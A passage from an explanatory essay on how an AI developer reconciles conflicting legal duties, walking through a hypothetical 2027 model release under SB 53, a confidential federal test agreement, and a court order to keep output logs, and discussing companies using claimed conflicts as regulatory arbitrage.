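3. Look for clauses that remove the conflict, such as equivalence clauses, rights to redact and exceptions for legal obligations.
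4. Ask the regulators in writing, and attach the exact text the company wants to publish or withhold. Merck's trouble over Fosamax shows why the wording of the request matters.
5. If the conflict remains, ask a court for a ruling before the deadline.
6. Until the ruling comes, choose the course that is easiest to reverse and harms outsiders least.
7. Write down the reasons at the time, including the options the company rejected and what each would have cost.
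8. Tell customers and the public whatever the law allows.
9. Set a date for reviewing the decision, and name the events that would bring it forward.

The two tests in step 6 can conflict. For example, deleting users' chats protects their privacy but is irreversible, while keeping them lets the company delete them later but exposes users to leaks. The company should then try to reduce the harm of the reversible option, for example by blocking its own staff's access to the chats. If it can't, it should give more weight to serious harm to outsiders than to the convenience of being able to change its mind.

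### One release with five duties

Suppose the San Francisco developer plans to release a new model on May 4, 2027, and must publish a release report by then. It is about to sign an agreement that lets a federal office test the model from April 5 to April 30, keeps the results confidential, and requires the developer to delete the testers' conversations afterward. But the judge in its copyright suit has ordered it to keep all of its models' output logs. In early March, its lawyers make the following list.

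| Duty | Source | Possible consequence of a breach | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a release report | SB 53; New York's act asks for much the same | Up to $1 million for a first violation | May 4 |
| Keep federal test results confidential | The agreement, and secrecy law for anything classified | Loss of the agreement; prison for disclosing classified material | From April 5 |
| Delete the testers' conversations | The agreement | Loss of the agreement, perhaps damages | April 30 |
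| Keep all output logs | Court order | Contempt or penalties in the lawsuit | In force, with no end date |
| Delete users' data when they ask | California privacy law | Fines | Normally 45 days after a request |

A large developer can probably publish the report SB 53 requires without breaching the confidentiality of a government test. SB 53 makes large developers summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can summarize its own tests, which are not confidential, and state that a government office also tested the model. It must not suggest that no one outside the company tested it, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

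If the agreement forbids even mentioning the test, the developer's options depend on the exceptions in state law. A developer that uses SB 53's right to redact must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A promise in an agreement is not a federal law, so it might not justify a redaction, but SB 53's exception for federal contracts would probably cover the promise. New York's act has no such exception. The simplest solution is to ask the office in March, before signing, for permission to say that the test took place.

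As explained earlier, users' deletion requests do not conflict with the order to keep logs. The developer should check that its customer contracts also let it keep data when the law requires it.

Two of the obligations do conflict, because on April 30 the agreement would require the developer to delete the testers' conversations and the court order would require it to keep them. The order outranks the agreement, but the conversations may contain classified questions about cyberattacks, which the developer could not lawfully give to a newspaper's lawyers.

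On March 15 the developer writes to the federal office to ask whether it will accept storage in a sealed archive instead of deletion, and whether the test can run on government computers so that the company never holds the conversations. On March 22 it asks the judge to exempt the test conversations, explaining that they are unlikely to show copying of anyone's articles. It should also tell the judge about the plan to use government computers, because a company that moves evidence out of the court's reach without saying so risks a penalty. Judges can narrow such orders, as Judge Wang did for ChatGPT Enterprise.

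Suppose the judge has not ruled by April 5. If the office agrees to use its own computers, the test can begin on time. If it insists on the developer's computers, the developer should keep the conversations in the archive and sign only if the office accepts that. If the office refuses, the developer should postpone the federal test and seek a faster ruling. The test is voluntary, so postponing it breaks no law, but the developer would lose an outside check on the model. It should arrange another tester or delay the release rather than launch with less testing than it promised in its framework.

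The order also covers ordinary users' chats with the new model from the first day. Before users start, the developer should tell them that a court has ordered it to keep their conversations, including deleted ones. They can then decide for themselves whether to use the model, so delaying the release until the judge narrows the order would be excessive. The developer should store the chats it keeps only for the court apart from its other data, and not train models on them. It can keep its jailbreak-detection logs for a shorter time, as long as it saves a copy for the court.

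On April 29 the federal office asks for two more weeks. The developer may refuse, since Executive Order 14409 creates no power to block a release, but it should ask what the testers have found. If they describe a specific danger, it should wait. Waiting breaks no state duty, because the release report is due only at release. If they have found nothing and want more time, the developer can reasonably proceed. If the government instead issues an export control order like the one in June 2026, the developer must obey it. Without a way to check users' nationality, it should withhold the model from everyone, which is far less disruptive than recalling it three days after launch.

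In a memo dated April 30, the developer records these choices and the drawbacks of the alternatives it rejected. The release report either mentions the federal test or explains the redaction. The developer schedules a review for June 1 or the day the judge rules, whichever comes first.

### When companies use conflict as an excuse

A company that claims to face conflicting laws gains some freedom to choose the one it prefers, which it may use. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, nomadsvagabonds makes this charge against OpenAI's 2025 letter, calling its language of harmonization an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage". The criticism has merit because the letter would have counted signing a code as compliance, whereas the equivalence clause that California enacted requires a developer to meet the standard it chooses. Federal tests and state reports also serve different purposes, since CAISI measures what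 a model can do, while SB 53 regulates what the company discloses and how it treats whistleblowers.

In OpenAI's defense, overlapping rules waste effort that a company could spend on safety, and asking a governor to change a bill is lawful lobbying, not evasion. The company has since changed its position. On August 22, 2026, after the July attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by adding monitoring during training, according to Alex Goryachev (2026).

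Companies that welcome regulation still prefer some rules to others. Lansing points out that Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, before endorsing the weaker SB 53.

The steps that involve outsiders guard best against this. A regulator can reject the company's reading of the law, and a judge can find that the two duties never conflicted. Disclosure helps because employees, customers and state attorneys general can check the claim against what they know. Listing every duty at the start makes it harder to leave out the inconvenient ones, and a review date keeps a temporary excuse from becoming permanent.

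The internal memo is weaker protection because the company writes it and its lawyers may keep it confidential. It is more useful if the board reads a year's memos together. If they show that the company found five conflicts and chose the cheaper duty every time, the problem is probably the company's motives rather than the law.

Regulators often don't answer letters, and a ruling can take longer than a product cycle, so the company will sometimes have to decide alone. It should then keep complying with the duty it wants to escape, unless a higher-ranking law forbids this or compliance would cause other people serious, irreversible harm.
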